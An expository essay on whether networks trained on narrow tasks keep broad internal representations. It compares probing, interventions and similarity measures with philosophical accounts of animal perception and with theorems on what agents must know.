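# Do machine learning systems trained on narrow tasks build narrow internal representations?

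## What it means for a representation to be narrow or broad

In machine learning, a representation is a pattern of activity inside a system that varies with some property of the system's input, or of the world the input comes from. Engineers often train a system to answer a single question, such as how far away the object in a picture is. The system's internal activity then has to vary with distance. It may also vary with the object's color, its shape and the direction of the light, even though the system isn't trained to report them. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy have all asked how much of this extra information remains after training, but mostly in different words and with different tests.

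### Why the training objective leaves the inside open

Most of the systems in question are artificial neural networks. A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and processes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after a simple step such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer produces the output. The network's internal activity is the set of numbers that the earlier layers produce for a given input.

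To train a network, engineers choose an objective, a formula that scores how far the outputs are from the desired ones. For a distance task, it might be the squared difference between reported and true distance, averaged over many examples. An algorithm then repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. The formula usually scores only the outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for looking inside networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

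Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different internal representations. Take a linear network with one hidden layer. It multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden activity, then multiplies that by W₂ to get the output, W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because the Qs cancel, but the hidden activity changes from W₁x to QW₁x. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives the full set of equally good solutions for networks of this kind. In some of them, the hidden layer includes parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, and W₂ cancels them, so the representation can be broader than the task requires. The paper also describes adjusting a handwritten-digit classifier until its hidden activity on 1,024 training images, drawn as a picture,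 looked like two elephants, without changing the predicted labels on the training set.

Braun and colleagues built that network on purpose, and their theory doesn't address which solution ordinary training reaches. It does identify one pressure toward narrowness. Among the linear networks, those least disturbed by random noise in their weights represent nothing irrelevant in the hidden layer. Requiring tolerance of noisy inputs or good performance on new data creates no such pressure. Ordinary training seems to favor small weights, which also pushes toward narrowness, so real networks may be much less broad than the algebra allows, though only experiments can show by how much.

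### Encoded, used, carried over

A narrow representation keeps only the distinctions that the training task needs. A broad one also keeps non-target properties, which vary in the training data but which the system is never trained to report. Breadth comes in degrees and can differ between layers of one network, since an early layer represents something close to the raw pixels and the last layer represents something close to the answer. According to the review *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a common ideal in machine learning is a representation that is both sufficient, containing all the task-relevant information in the input, and minimal, containing no other information. A perfectly narrow representation would be minimal in this sense.

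If the activity of a network trained to estimate distance varies with color, three separate questions arise. The first is whether color is *encoded*, so that an observer could read it from the activity. The second is whether color is *used*, so that the network's distance estimate depends on it. The third is whether color *carries over*, so that the network learns a new task about color better than one trained from scratch. Much of the confusion in this area comes from answering one of these questions with evidence about another.

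A network can encode a property that none of its later layers use, or encode one in a form that is hard to extract. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain information about what object a person is looking at, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. Transfer to a new task depends on the relevant information being present in a convenient form, regardless of whether the original task used it.

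### A world with three properties

Imagine a world in which every object is near or far, red or blue, and round or square. All eight combinations are equally common, so the three properties are independent. The task is to report whether an object is near or far.

One bit is enough for that. A network could sort the eight states into two groups of four, with one pattern of activity for "near" and another for "far", and lose all other information about the state. Another network could keep all three bits, with a separate pattern for each state, and have a last layer that reads only the distance bit. Both networks get every answer right, so their answers alone can't show which network is which.

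Researchers can distinguish the narrow code from the full code with a probe, a small model trained to read some property from a network's internal activity. A probe trained to read color from the narrow code scores 50%, because half the near objects are red and so are half the far ones. One trained on the full code scores 100%.

But the same probe also scores 100% on a plain copy of the input, with no network involved, and it will do as well on an untrained network. Three or more linear units with random weights mix the three input numbers but almost never lose any of them, and a linear probe can undo the mixing. So the perfect score on the full code shows that training did not discard color, but it is no evidence that training built anything. For evidence of that, the probe has to do better on the trained network than on both the raw input and an untrained network of the same design. Even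 then, the last layer may give color a weight of zero, and the only way to find out is to change the color part of the activity and see whether the answer changes.

### Probes and their controls

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The probe only takes a weighted sum of the activity values. Researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some want the simplest probe available, so that its success can be attributed to the representation, and others want the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the representation.

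The three-property world shows why both have a point. Suppose a network keeps distance, shape and, in place of color, a bit for whether the object is one of the "matching" kinds (near and red, or far and blue). All eight states still have their own patterns, but a linear probe can get color right in at most six of them, while a probe with a hidden layer gets all eight. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for grammar in language models, where non-linear probes recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that a property is absent. A powerful probe carries the opposite risk, because it may work out the property itself or memorize its examples. Barez and colleagues describe a standard check called the control task, in which researchers train the same kind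 of probe on the same inputs with random labels, then subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels.

That check detects an overpowered probe, but not a property that was already easy to read before training. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a network that assembles molecules step by step. Their random-label controls came out at chance. A linear probe explained 0.586 of the variation in drug-likeness from the trained network's activity, and 0.581 from an untrained network's with the same design. Training added at most 0.036 for any of the eleven properties they probed. They tried only one random set of starting weights, but with gaps this small, a second set would be unlikely to change the conclusion. Training did teach the network something, since only the trained version could produce good molecules, but the probes were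 the wrong tool for detecting it. *FactoryBench* (2026) reports the same pattern for a language model given signals from industrial machines. Whether a machine had a fault was as easy to read from raw signal statistics (0.83) or from an untrained network (0.84) as from the trained model.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can even reverse the conclusion. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used pictures of large letters made up of small copies of another letter. They could read either letter from an untrained image network more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% by chance. After they trained the network to report one of the letters, they could read the other less often than before, though still more often than chance. Someone who probed only the trained network would have concluded that training had added this information, when it had partly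 removed it.

### Interventions

An intervention changes the internal activity directly and checks whether the output changes as it should. Barez and colleagues describe two main kinds. In removal, researchers take the direction w that a probe has found for a property and subtract the part of the activity h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

They then run the remaining layers on h′. If performance drops, the removed part mattered. In patching, they run the network on two inputs that differ in the property, copy the relevant part of the activity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes to match. In the three-property world, copying the distance bit from the run for a near object into the run for a far one flips the answer, while copying the color bit has no effect.

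Removing or editing a representation gives the best evidence of whether a network uses it, but the results can mislead. Removal may make no difference because the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere. An edit may produce the expected change through pathways that play no part in normal operation. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that many common methods push activity outside the range it occupies on real inputs. This is sometimes harmless, but sometimes it activates such pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that there is no ground truth in a real network for telling which has happened.

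### Comparing whole networks

Probes and interventions need a property to look for. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, does without one and scores how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for this purpose. Write the two networks' activity on the same inputs as tables X and Y, one row per input, and shift each column so that it averages zero. Linear CKA is then

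‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Ignoring rotation is what lets CKA match up corresponding layers in networks that started from different random weights.

CKA similarity is a poor measure of breadth. If each property in the three-property world is written as +1 or −1, the narrow distance code and the full code score 1/√3, or about 0.58. Tripling the full code's distance signal raises the score to 0.99, even though a probe can still read color and shape perfectly. A network can therefore score high against a narrow network and still represent all three properties. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues more generally that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, and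 *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that a score normally covers only the inputs in the sample. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained networks share structure with one another far above chance, so similarity scores need baselines as much as probing does.

### Two things called a world model

People who claim that a network has a broad representation often say it has learned a "world model", a phrase with two meanings. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), a study of networks trained on variants of the board game Othello, uses it for a state model, which is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data, such as the position on the board. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by acting and receiving rewards, a world model is a transition model, which predicts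 the next state from the current state and an action.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell borrows a comparison from Jacob Andreas. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but showing where the planets will be tomorrow takes an orrery, a model with moving parts. The full code in the three-property world is like the map. If we added a lever that turns red objects blue, the code would still contain nothing about what the lever does. So a probe that recovers the state of a system is not evidence that the network can predict what an action would do to it.

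### Why it matters which kind a network has

A network's reliability depends mainly on which of the features it represents it uses to reach its answer. Mitchell recounts how a network for classifying skin lesions learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer, because the training photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. A cue like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, is called a shortcut. A broad representation doesn't by itself prevent a network from relying on shortcuts, since the network might encode the lesion's border in fine detail and still base its classification on the ruler.

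Privacy depends on what a network encodes. If a network's activity reveals a patient's sex or age, anyone with access to that activity can train a probe to extract it, whether or not the network's output depends on it. An untrained network might leak just as much, which would be important for understanding what training does but would make little difference to the patient's privacy. Barez and colleagues consider audits for sensitive information a proper use of probes, but they warn against concluding from a weak probe that a property is not encoded.

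Whether a system *perceives* the properties it encodes is a harder question. Baker and colleagues observe that on the loosest reading of "representation", a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. Most philosophers require more than that, commonly that a representation can be wrong. For example, someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side of a cup, which suggests that their visual system has misrepresented where the cup is. Yet their visual signals carry as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's, and a probe trained on them would easily find the cup.

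## What philosophers say perceivers represent

The prism glasses suggest that carrying information about a property isn't enough for representing it, and that something else must determine what an animal or a person represents. Proposals from biologists, psychologists and philosophers range from the view that vision recovers the shapes and positions of everything in sight to the view that an animal registers only the few things that matter to its way of life.

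An animal has no training objective, but there are things it must do to survive and breed. A narrow perceiver, in an animal's case, registers only the distinctions that those activities need. (Philosophers also use "narrow content" as a technical term for content that depends only on what is inside a creature's skin, which is a different issue.)

### Scenes, signs and opportunities for action

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr described seeing as working out from images what is in the world and where. In his account, the visual system first marks the places where brightness changes sharply, then estimates the depth and slant of each visible surface relative to the viewer, and finally describes the shapes of objects independently of viewpoint. No stage depends on what the viewer wants to do, so the same description could serve for grasping a cup, reaching around it or recognizing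 it the next day.

Part of Marr's case came from the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington. Some of her patients, who had damage to the left side of the brain, could no longer name an object or say what it was for, but they could still see its shape. Marr concluded that vision can deliver a description of shape without any knowledge of purpose. These cases show that people represent an object's shape separately from its function, but not that vision describes things nobody has a use for, since the patients still needed shape to pick things up. Marr also didn't extend the account to every animal. He thought a housefly probably had no representation of surfaces, only a few triggers for landing and for chasing other flies.

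The biologist Jakob von Uexküll started from animals of this simpler kind. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he described a tick waiting on a twig for a mammal to pass. The smell of butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, makes the tick let go. If it lands on something warm, it crawls through the hair until it reaches bare skin, bores in and drinks. It will drink any liquid of the right temperature, not only blood. Uexküll called the world as it exists for an animal its *Umwelt*. He held that the tick's *Umwelt* contains little besides these few signs and doesn't include the mammal's color or shape.

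Uexküll's evidence was about what triggers each of the tick's movements. It shows which cues the tick's behavior depends on, but it can't rule out that the tick's nervous system also registers things that never affect the behavior under observation. To find out, someone would have to record from inside the animal.

The psychologist James J. Gibson, in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), proposed that animals perceive affordances, the opportunities for action that their surroundings offer them. Affordances depend on the animal's body. A flat, rigid surface at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but not to a toddler, who finds it chest-high. William Warren tested this idea in 1984 with pictures of steps. Tall people judged that they could climb higher steps without using their hands than short people did, but both groups set the maximum step height at about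 0.88 of their own leg length.

Gibson also argued that perceivers don't need to build inner representations, because the light reaching a moving observer has enough structure to specify the surfaces around them. When someone walks forward, for example, the whole scene seems to stream outward from the point they are heading for. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1981 that this account needs some limit on which properties perceivers can pick up directly. Without one, a theorist could explain any perceptual achievement by saying that the perceiver picked up the relevant property.

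Gibson's animals may perceive nearly as broadly as Marr's people, even though affordances sound narrow because they depend on the perceiver's body and abilities. An animal that perceives every way of moving through a room has registered most of the room's layout.

### What the frog's optic nerve carries

Philosophers have argued about these questions mostly by discussing frogs. A frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, and it will leap at almost any small object that moves like an insect. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) describes experiments to find out what the frog's brain receives from its eye. The researchers recorded from single fibers in the optic nerve and from the fibers' endings in the tectum, the part of the brain they lead to. They used a magnet to move objects around the inside of a gray metal hemisphere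 in front of the frog's eye. Earlier researchers had mostly flashed spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues wanted to show the frog a wider range of things, including some that it would eat or flee.

They found four main kinds of fiber, each responding to its own small region of the scene. One kind fires when a sharp edge enters its region, and keeps firing if the edge stops there. Another responds only to moving edges. A third responds to dimming, most strongly when something large and dark comes into view.

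The fourth kind, called convexity detectors, made the paper famous. These fibers fire when a small dark object enters their region and keep firing if it stops there. The object can be no more than about three degrees across, roughly the width of two fingers at arm's length. The fibers did not respond when the straight edge of a large dark square entered first, but they did when a corner entered first. Brightening or dimming the room made little difference.

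In one demonstration, Lettvin and colleagues waved a color photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, and the fiber did not fire. It fired vigorously when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. They wrote that they were tempted to call these fibers "bug perceivers".

The recordings don't fully support the name. The frogs lay still on a cork platform throughout, so the experiment doesn't connect the fibers to the snap of the tongue. The fibers respond to a small, dark, sharply outlined object that moves relative to its background, which could be a bug or a bead on a thread.

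Philosophers have paid too little attention to the fibers that respond to stationary edges. Together with the convexity detectors, they outnumber the other two kinds by thirty to one. So the frog's optic nerve carries much information about things that aren't moving, even though the frog ignores motionless food. An observer who inferred the frog's *Umwelt* from its feeding would have left those edges out. The frog encodes more than it uses for feeding, though it may use the information about edges for something else, such as steering around obstacles.

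Lettvin and colleagues also argued that the properties experimenters find in a nervous system depend on what they think to show it. They compared the eye to a man who watches the clouds and reports them to a weather station in code. Someone who tried to crack the code by flashing lights at him would fail, because the code describes clouds.

### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

The recordings are consistent with the signal from the frog's eye meaning "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". If the frog snaps at the bead, it has made a mistake on the first two readings, but on the third it saw correctly and was unlucky that the bead wasn't food.

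Fodor argued that evolution doesn't settle what the frog's signal represents either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) starts the argument from the deliberately artificial assumption that, in the frog's habitat, all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies. A frog that snaps at flies then gets exactly the same meals as a frog that snaps at small dark moving things. So however the signal helped the frog's ancestors, we can describe it equally well as a detector of flies or of small dark moving things.

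The difficulty remains without the assumption. The signal responded to small dark moving things and led ancestral frogs to catch them. This fed the frogs, which helped them survive and breed. Every step helped the signal spread, so the question of what natural selection favored it *for* has several correct answers.

Philosophers also ask why the signal is about anything outside the animal. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, discusses a cluster of cells in the toad's midbrain that fires when a worm is in view. The same cells fire when there is a worm-shaped image on the retina, so why isn't their firing about the image? Garson favors an answer from Fred Dretske. A kangaroo rat might detect rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and be able to learn to detect them by smell as well. No fixed list of stimulations covers everything that might set off its snake signal over its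 lifetime, but the stimulations all have the snake in common. Dretske accepted that the question has no clear answer for an organism with only one way of detecting a thing, such as a bacterium that steers by an internal magnet.

### Deciding by function

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander try to use biological function to determine what the frog represents. Roughly, a thing's function is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of the eyeblink reflex. Most blinks are pointless because nothing was going to hit the eye, but the few that kept something out explain why the reflex persists. So a mechanism can have a function that it usually fails to perform, which is how function-based theories allow for error. On several of these theories, functions can come from an individual's learning as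 well as from evolution, because learning keeps the responses that worked.

Millikan determines what a signal means by looking at the system that uses it and asking what conditions explain that system's past successes. In the frog, that system is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue, and its function is to get food into the frog. It succeeded because there was frog food at the place and time of the signal, so the signal means something like "frog food here, now". It doesn't mean "fly", because any other edible insect would also have fed the frog, or "small dark moving thing", because a bead wouldn't have.

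Critics reply that success depended on other things too, since a diseased fly or a nearby crow might have killed the frog. The signal would then seem to mean "uninfected food with no crow about". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of signaling all that only if something reaching the eye carried information about it, and nothing does. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the content depend on what the eye can detect as well as on what the tongue mechanism needs.

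Paul Pietroski pressed the objection with an invented species, the kimu. Kimu are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to watch the sunrise. There they happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and this is the only reason the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run to join them. Millikan accepts the result and argues that a signal needn't represent what causes it, since a tortoise can hardly see that something is nutritious and yet must represent it as food somehow.

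Neander holds that what a signal represents depends on the function of the system that produces it. Sensory systems have the function of responding to certain causes by going into certain states, and each state represents the cause it is supposed to respond to. A frog's eye can't detect nutritional value, and natural selection can't have favored a sensitivity that no frog ever had. The frog's signal therefore means "small dark moving thing", and the kimu's brain state means "red". On this theory, the frog that snaps at a bead isn't mistaken, but a frog with damage to the thalamus, a relay center in the brain, is mistaken when it lunges at an experimenter's hand or even at its own legs.

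Neander argues that the signal isn't about light or the retina because the system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way around. Todd Ganson has objected that Neander's insistence on causes makes it hard to explain how a perceptual state could represent distance, since people judge distance partly from cues that are statistically correlated with it but not caused by it.

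The choice between the two theories depends partly on what the content is supposed to explain. "Frog food" helps explain why frogs that snap still exist. "Small dark moving thing" explains which objects a living frog will snap at, and researchers can test it without knowing anything about the frog's ancestors. It also fits the usual assumption in vision science that perceivers register a thing's visible surface before anything deeper about it. Neander's reading is more useful for finding out which distinctions a perceiver makes. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, think we don't need to choose, because a frog's signal may not have such a precise meaning.

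Both theories imply that an exact physical copy of a person could represent nothing, which many people find hard to accept. Donald Davidson imagined a freak collision of particles that produces such a copy of him, the Swampman. Swampman would talk and act just as Davidson did. But because nothing in it has a history of selection or learning, none of its states would have functions, and so none would represent anything. Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about such a creature are wrong, just as someone in 1700 could have been wrong to think there might be water that wasn't H₂O. If they are right, we can't determine what a brain represents from recordings of it alone, however detailed.

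### Signals that describe and direct at once

Millikan argues that the simplest representations describe a fact and direct an action at the same time. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen calls its chicks to food, the call describes a fact (there is food here) and directs an action (come here and eat). The call leads the chicks to move without their first forming a belief about where the food is, consulting a desire to eat, and working out what to do.

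The honeybee's waggle dance works in the same way. It varies with the direction and distance of the nectar, and the other bees' flight varies with the dance. There is evidence that the dance leads the other bees to mark the nectar's location on an internal map. Millikan still counts a bee's mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation if the bee only ever uses it to fly there.

She reads Gibson's affordances along the same lines, although Gibson himself avoided talk of inner representations. An animal that perceives a gap in a hedge as a way through registers, in a single state, both how things are laid out and what it could do about it. In *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, Millikan (2001) adds that even the most primitive representations are mostly about things at a distance from the animal, so being closely tied to action doesn't limit them to representing the animal's own body.

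This suggests that a perceiver can also be narrow in how it can use what it represents. Two animals could register exactly the same properties and still differ greatly in what they can do with them. The bee's mark may be precise about where the nectar is, but the bee can use it for only one thing. A purely descriptive representation is one that an animal can store without any immediate use for it and later combine with whatever goal it then has. Millikan thinks this takes more advanced machinery, including some capacity for inference.

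The idea may not fit the theory it came from. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if simple representations are of this double kind, then the core claims of function-based theories make every representation double. Even an idle belief about ancient history would count, which would remove much of the reason for introducing the category. The contrast between signals with one use and signals with many doesn't depend on this dispute, because it can be observed in behavior.

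### Temperature and the organism's interests

Kathleen Akins thinks most of these philosophers start from the wrong picture of the senses, in which a sense organ is an instrument that measures some feature of the outside world and passes on the reading. In *Of sensory systems and the "aboutness" of mental states* (1996), she argues that the senses are "narcissistic", in that their signals depend on what the organism needs and don't describe the world neutrally.

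The main example is the skin's sense of temperature. According to the summary of the argument in *Closing the Representational Gap* (Parchment, 2016), it would meet three conditions if it were an instrument in the usual sense. The same temperature would always produce the same signal, equal changes in temperature would produce equal changes in the signal, and the signals would be "servile", giving later stages of the nervous system an unbiased report to interpret.

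Human skin fails all three. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water. Someone wading slowly into a cold lake feels the cold far more sharply at the belly than at the feet, because the density of cold receptors varies over the body. A cold receptor can fire at the same rate at a low temperature and at a much higher one, so its rate alone doesn't determine the temperature. The head reacts much more strongly to cold than the feet do, which makes sense if the system's function is to protect the brain. Parchment suggests that the receptors signal less that "it is this cold up here" than that "it is *too* cold up here".

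Akins concludes that for some senses, researchers should ask "What is it doing?" and that "What is it detecting?" may be the wrong question. The signals from these senses may not be about anything in the usual way.

The philosopher Crawford Elder replied in 1998 that Millikan's theory already begins with what a sense is doing. On that theory, the first function of a sensory system is to switch on the animal's movements and steer them. Steering works only if it depends on features of the outside world. A frog's tongue has to go where the food is, and no simple mechanism could send it there reliably without some connection to the food's position. So a signal can serve the organism's interests and still be about the world. Elder added that the details are probably quite different for temperature than for senses that work at a distance, such as sight and smell, which makes temperature risky to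 generalize from.

Everyday touch supports Elder. According to *Thermal touch*, an encyclopedia article on the skin's temperature sense, people tell metal from wood or plastic by how much an object cools the skin on contact. The immediate signal is about the state of the skin and is as biased as Akins describes, but people still use it to learn what an object is made of. Akins's examples do establish the narrower point that a sensory signal needn't copy any physical scale. Someone who expected a cold receptor's firing to correspond exactly to degrees Celsius could easily conclude, wrongly, that it carries no information about temperature.

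Parchment extends the argument to vision, citing studies in which people carrying a heavy load judged distances to be longer, and better softball hitters judged the ball to be bigger. Vision scientists dispute such findings, partly because participants may guess what the experimenters expect and adjust their answers. These studies are a weaker basis for the claim than the facts about skin.

### Perceptual constancy

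Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), largely agrees that sensations of heat and cold don't represent the world, but holds that vision does. He attributes the difference to perceptual constancy, the capacity to register a property as the same while sensory stimulation changes. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, illustrate it with a square table. As someone walks around the table, its image on the retina keeps changing. Any one of those images could have come from a table of a different shape, and the whole sequence from a table that was changing shape, but the person sees one square table throughout.

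The visual system does this by favoring likely causes over unlikely ones, and a table is very unlikely to keep changing shape. Burge takes this explanation from the tradition of vision science that Marr's work brought to maturity. The process is automatic, and the perceiver doesn't have to know or apply any rules. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge compares it to the solar system, which moves according to Kepler's laws without representing them. The resulting state responds to the table rather than to any particular image, so it can be accurate or inaccurate about the table.

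Burge thinks function-based theories confuse accuracy with usefulness. Suppose an animal's predator detector often goes off when there is no predator, and running away each time makes the animal stronger and faster. The alarms are then useful even though they are false. Millikan can allow for any number of false alarms, since a blink reflex produces many of them. The case is harder for function-based theories if the false alarms are part of what made the detector worth having, because then they are part of its function.

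Constancy doesn't cleanly separate systems that represent from systems that don't. In *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation*, Gross describes Burge's example of salmon returning to their breeding grounds. A salmon swings its head from side to side, samples the water, and swims toward the side with more of the chemical traces from home. It holds its course while the water around it changes, which is a kind of constancy. Burge denies that it is a *perceptual* constancy, because one can explain the whole process without saying that the salmon represents a direction. Black newsprint in sunlight reflects far more light than white paper does indoors, yet it still looks black. Burge argues that the best scientific explanation of this constancy does have to mention representations.

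As Gross notes, constancy therefore can't serve as a neutral test for perception. One must decide whether explaining a given constancy requires representation before one can decide whether it is perceptual. Burge accepts this, and doesn't claim to define perception in other terms. But a researcher who is unsure about the salmon still has no independent way to find out.

Adams and Maher object that constancy can't explain why some sensory responses represent things and others don't. A constancy mechanism gives the same response to many different inputs. If a simple sensory response isn't right or wrong about anything, it is hard to see why responding to a wider range of inputs would change that. Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, complains that Burge settles the hard cases by stipulation. Burge classifies smell as mostly non-perceptual because it shows few constancies, and says much the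 same about the visual states that guide a bee in fast flight. But biologists attribute content to those states, and people's sense of temperature seems to get things wrong. Schwarz also points to successful statistical models of perception that involve content but don't tie it to constancy.

These objections count against constancy as a definition of perception, but it is still just as useful as evidence. If an animal's response follows an object's color while the lighting changes, the animal is tracking something about the object, whether or not we call that perception. But constancy doesn't show how many properties the animal tracks. Burge imagines an animal that perceives only lightness or color, not even where the color is, and closes its shell in response. That animal would be a perceiver in Burge's full sense, and about as narrow as one could be.

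### What would show that a perceiver is narrow

To classify an animal or a person as a narrow or broad perceiver, an experimenter would have to look for different things under each account.

| Account | Narrow perceiver | Broad perceiver | Observation that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marr | Has triggers for particular responses | Describes shapes and positions for general use | Whether it copes with a new task that depends on shape or position |
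| Uexküll | Responds to a few signs | Responds to many features of its surroundings | Which changes to an object alter the animal's behavior |
| Gibson | Perceives few opportunities for action | Perceives many, and so most of the layout | Whether its choices shift with its own size and abilities |
| Millikan | Has signals that each serve one use | Stores facts and combines them with changing goals | What uses the signal, and what past success depended on |
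| Neander | Has senses whose function is to respond to few features | Has senses whose function is to respond to many | Which features drive the signal when they vary separately |
| Akins | Has signals scaled to its own needs | Has signals that follow an outside quantity evenly | Whether the same stimulus gives the same signal everywhere on the body and after any history |
| Burge | Has constancy for one property | Has constancies for many properties | Whether responses stay with the object as light, distance and angle change |

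## What theorems say a task requires a system to know

Philosophers can argue about what a frog represents partly because nobody has written down exactly what a frog has to do. Engineers write down what their systems have to do, so mathematicians can prove how much a system must know about its surroundings to succeed. A system often needs to know very little to answer a single question, but to achieve a wide range of long-term goals, it must know roughly how everything named in those goals will behave.

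### The least a task requires

A minimal sufficient representation separates two situations exactly when they have different right answers. In the three-property world, the one-bit code for distance meets this condition for the distance task. If the system must also report color, the minimal sufficient code has two bits and still leaves out shape.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the idea to agents that have to remember what they have seen. An agent bets on what will happen after some sequence of actions. Its memory is sufficient if it determines the best bet in every test, and minimal if it keeps only the distinctions that confident bets depend on. Suppose someone puts an object in a box and closes it, so the agent can no longer see whether the object is red or blue. The two colors are equally common, and some later event has a 90% chance of happening if the object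 is red and a 10% chance if it is blue. An agent that forgets the color will win half its bets on the event, while one that remembers it can win 90%. An agent that wins nearly 90% must therefore have remembered the color. But if none of the tests depends on color, an agent can forget it and do just as well. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep a distinction that its goals never test.

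### Models that only have to be right about value

Some systems use a transition model to plan ahead. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a model only has to be right about the quantities that the planner calculates from it. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. A planner can work out values by starting with a guess v and repeatedly replacing it with

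new v(s) = the average of r(s, a) + γv(s′)

where r is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The average is over the actions that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) might select and over the states that might follow. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and guesses, if they produce the same updates for all of them.

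Suppose an agent in the three-property world can move objects and pull a lever that changes their color. Its rewards depend only on distance. One model predicts distances correctly but predicts colors at random. As long as the agent's guesses about future reward depend only on distance, this model updates them exactly as the true model would, so the agent can plan perfectly with a model that is wrong about color. Grimm and colleagues think this principle explains the success of several systems, including DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, though only experiments on MuZero can show what it learned.

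Trying to model everything can even hurt when a system can represent only a limited range of models. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model in that range that best fits all the observed transitions may give wrong updates, even when another model in the range would give the right ones. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that older methods of model learning carry this risk because they ignore how the agent will use the model.

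The argument for narrowness weakens as the model has more uses. In a world with S states, A actions and known rewards, m independent policies and k independent value functions limit the acceptable transition models to a set with at most S(SA − mk) dimensions. With 20 states and 5 actions, a transition model has 1,900 free numbers. Five policies and ten value functions leave at most 1,000 of them free. If there are twenty value functions instead of ten, none are free, and only the true model is acceptable.

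Acting optimally for even one goal requires some knowledge of the environment. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), an optimal policy for any reward that isn't the same everywhere contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, which is the most that a list of one action per state can hold but far too little to determine the environment's 1,900 transition probabilities.

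### Long-term goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at many long-term goals must have an internal model of its world. For such agents, this rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 claim that intelligent behavior needs no internal model because an agent can keep looking at the world, which is "its own best model". Richens and colleagues also point out that an older result, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's "good regulator theorem" (1970), shows only that the state must determine a good controller's actions, with no randomness. A controller that always does the same thing meets that condition, so the theorem doesn't prove, as it was supposed to, that anything able to control a system well must be a model of that system.

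The agent lives in a world with a finite number of states. It always sees the current state, the transition probabilities never change, and it can get from any state to any other. Each goal is either a sequence of sub-goals (such as "reach the door, then turn the handle and find the door open") or a choice between several such sequences. The *goal depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent with *failure rate* δ has, for every goal up to depth n, a chance of success at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. An agent with δ = 0.1 may still fail most of the time on a goal if the best possible agent would too.

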